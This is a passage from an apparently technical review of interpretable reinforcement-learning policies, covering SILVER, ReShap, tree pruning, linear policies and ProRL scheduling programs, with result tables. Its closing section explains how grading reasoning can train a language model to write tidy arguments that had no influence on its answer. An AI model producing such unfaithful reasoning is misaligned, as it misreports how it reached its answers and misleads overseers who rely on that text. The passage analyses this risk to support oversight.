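*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends it to more actions. Ms Pac-Man has nine actions, so the method makes nine groups and finds one border state for each pair, or 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 in total. The chase game RoadRunner has 18 actions and 153 border states. The original network then supplies the action for each border state, and the method fits a tree or one of two kinds of formula to these examples.

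The best trees slightly outscored the networks they came from, a PPO network in Ms Pac-Man and DQN and A2C networks in RoadRunner. However, the DQN tree chose the same action as its network in only 54.7% of states, so it explains the network poorly even though it could be a good replacement for it. A formula derived from the PPO network in Ms Pac-Man scored badly even though it agreed with the network in 82.9% of states.

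In the user study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning looked at four Ms Pac-Man states and used the tree to work out the agent's action. The researchers recorded their accuracy, time and trust. The tree contains tests such as "feature 12 is at most 14,173", where feature 12 is an unnamed number that a neural network calculates from the image. A participant could follow the tree perfectly without knowing whether that number relates to ghosts. The task therefore measures simulatability and can't show whether people understood the agent's reasons. The study also didn't compare the tree with another type of explanation.

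*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), a successor by a partly overlapping team, fits its trees and formulas to all the states that the network visits during 1,000 episodes instead of using border states. The table shows the return of each readable policy as a percentage of the original network's return. It leaves out two A2C networks that always took the same action, since any method could copy them.

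| Task and original network | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

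Linear regression failed largely because of how it represents actions. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. Linear regression treats these labels as quantities, so an output halfway between "left" and "right" fires the main engine. Logistic regression is also a simple formula, but it avoids this problem by giving each action its own score. Linear regression's failure is therefore weak evidence that readable policies must perform badly.

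Closer agreement with the network didn't mean a higher return here either. In LunarLander, the DQN tree chose the same action as the network in 78.0% of states and the logistic formula did so in 73.0%, but the formula's return was more than four times the tree's.

The trees' high scores don't show that small trees perform well, because Qian and colleagues print trees with three levels for readability but calculate the scores with the full trees. Shapley values are not used to fit the policies, so leaving them out wouldn't change the scores. The 50-person user study also seems to concern a different tree. Its four questions use feature values in the thousands, which are consistent with the tree from the earlier SILVER work, whereas the thresholds in the ReShap example are 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08.

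### Pruning a tree

Ringer and Tokic start with a large tree and cut it down, checking the return as they go. They first distilled ten networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. These are six of the results:

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
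| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees lost little return in the simpler tasks but about half of it in the last two. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few for those two tasks, although a tree of that size is already far too large for a person to understand as a whole.

Their main pruning method counts how often the agent uses each part of the tree, removes the least-used parts and runs the smaller tree. It keeps the change if the new return is at least

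min( max(R_previous − Δ, floor), R_original − Δ )

Suppose the original tree scores 100, Δ is 5 and the floor is 80. If the last tree scored 90, the next one needs 85. Returns can keep falling this way, but never below 80. If the last tree scored 110 by luck, the next one needs only 95.

In a version of LunarLander with continuous engine power, the network scored 262 and the full tree 236.5. A tree with 126 leaves scored 163.5, but one with 32 leaves scored 206.4, slightly above the usual threshold of 200 for solving the task. Some of the smaller tree's advantage may be chance, because returns varied greatly between episodes (the standard deviation for the 32-leaf tree was 91). Picking the best of a long series of noisy results also tends to overstate performance.

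Pruning by use could also make an agent less robust. A branch that handles a rare gust of wind may never run during normal tests, so removing it wouldn't lower the measured return. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely used parts are crucial, so they check the return after each cut, but this check covers only the tested conditions. A developer who cares about gusts would need to include them both when counting use and when measuring the return.

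### Improving a linear policy

Yi and colleagues keep the weighted sum and try to estimate its weights better. They work with batch reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions and can't try new ones.

Their starting point is ridge regression, a standard way of preventing noisy data from producing extreme weights. It reduces the influence of each pattern in the data by the factor

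σ / (σ + λ)

where σ measures how strongly the pattern appears and λ is the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, a strong pattern with σ = 9 keeps 90% of its influence, and a faint one with σ = 0.1 keeps about 9%. This suppresses noise but also weakens patterns that the data support well. The new method replaces the factor with a more general one, called a spectral filter, and chooses λ automatically.

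Yi and colleagues report that their method matched or beat comparable methods in simulations and on records from Kuaishou, a video platform, and Taobao, a shopping site. Better estimation can reduce the performance lost to imperfect training, but the policy is still a weighted sum. To represent the medicine that works best at a moderate dose, someone would have to add a suitable feature, such as the square of the dose. This would avoid the performance loss from the smaller policy class, but it would take human effort.

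They prefer this approach over explaining a network afterwards, partly because Rudin also argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model redundant. That argument applies to an explanation that reproduces the whole policy, but not to one that accounts for a single decision, since it couldn't replace the network.

### Deeper programs for scheduling

Readable policies have a practical advantage in scheduling, because factories already use simple rules that staff understand. In the job-shop problem, each job must pass through several machines in a set order, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents ProRL, which generates short programs that switch between five established rules, such as "shortest processing time first".

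The conditions in these programs use five named quantities. One program begins by choosing "most work remaining first" if

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD measures how evenly work is spread over the machines, JD compares the time remaining on the jobs, and ST compares the jobs' shortest remaining operations. If all five equal 0.5, the sum is 0.235 and the rule applies. If ST rises to 0.7, the sum falls to −0.133 and the program moves on to its next condition. The calculation is easy to follow, but it's harder to explain why a factory should switch rules at that point.

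ProRL tries small changes to the program's structure and tunes the numbers separately for each structure, without imitating a network. Deeper programs can be stronger because they divide situations more finely. Hu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

(L_V + L_Q) / (1 − γ) × cᵈ

Here d is the depth of the program, and c is a number below 1 that measures how much each condition shrinks the range of situations it divides. L_V and L_Q measure how quickly the best achievable returns change between similar situations, and γ is the discount factor. If c is 0.5, each extra level halves the limit on the loss. But a program with four levels can contain 15 conditions with six numbers each, or 90 numbers in total. Hu and colleagues set the maximum depth to 4 because large programs are hard to understand.

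The formula compares the program with the best policy that uses the same five quantities and five rules, so it doesn't count the performance the agent loses by being limited to them. The benefit of depth may also be smaller than the example suggests. If the range of situations is a five-dimensional cube, cutting it in half along one side shortens its longest diagonal by only about 8%.

The table shows how much longer each method's schedules took than the best known ones, so lower is better. The neural scheduler is the best of several that build or improve whole schedules, and CP-SAT is a conventional optimisation program run with a one-hour limit.

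| Jobs × machines | Best fixed rule | PPO network choosing rules | ProRL | Best neural scheduler | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.71% | 16.96% | 9.14% | 6.50% | 0.02% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.44% | 20.83% | 14.87% | 12.70% | 2.80% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.57% | 16.67% | 7.08% | 6.70% | 2.80% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.74% | 7.06% | 1.02% | 1.70% | 3.90% |

ProRL clearly beat the PPO network that chose among existing rules. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which arrives only when the whole schedule is finished, making it hard for PPO to judge earlier choices. If so, the program's advantage comes from easier training. Neural schedulers that weren't limited to choosing rules did better in three of these four sizes, which suggests that the restriction still reduces performance.

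ProRL also trained on each scheduling problem separately, with 10,000 practice schedules per problem, so its scores don't show whether a program written for one set of jobs would work on another. That question is part of a wider dispute over whether programs generalise better than networks.

### When a model writes its own explanation

Many language models trained by reinforcement learning write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read that text as an explanation without needing a decision tree or separate program. The text is useful only if it is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

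Training can make an agent's written reasoning less faithful. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and another 0.5 for reasoning that looks sound. An agent that answers correctly and reports that it guessed earns 1 point. If it gives the same answer with a tidy argument that had no influence on that answer, it earns 1.5. Training will therefore favour the tidy argument, although reporting the guess is more faithful.

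One way to remove this pressure is to hide the reasoning from the grader and reward only the answer. This may reduce performance because the grader can no longer reward a good intermediate step in an attempt that ends in a wrong answer. On long problems, where correct answers are rare at first, the model might learn more slowly. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't guarantee that it is faithful, since the same network produces the reasoning and the answer, and training on one can change the other.

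Requiring readable text could also restrict a language model. A model might solve some problems more efficiently with abbreviations or internal numbers that mean nothing to a person. Requiring ordinary language would then rule out some effective policies, as requiring a small decision tree does. The comparisons of trees, formulas and programs don't show how much performance a language model would lose. Measuring the loss would require training the same model with and without the restriction, then comparing both its performance and how well people can predict its behaviour from what it writes.
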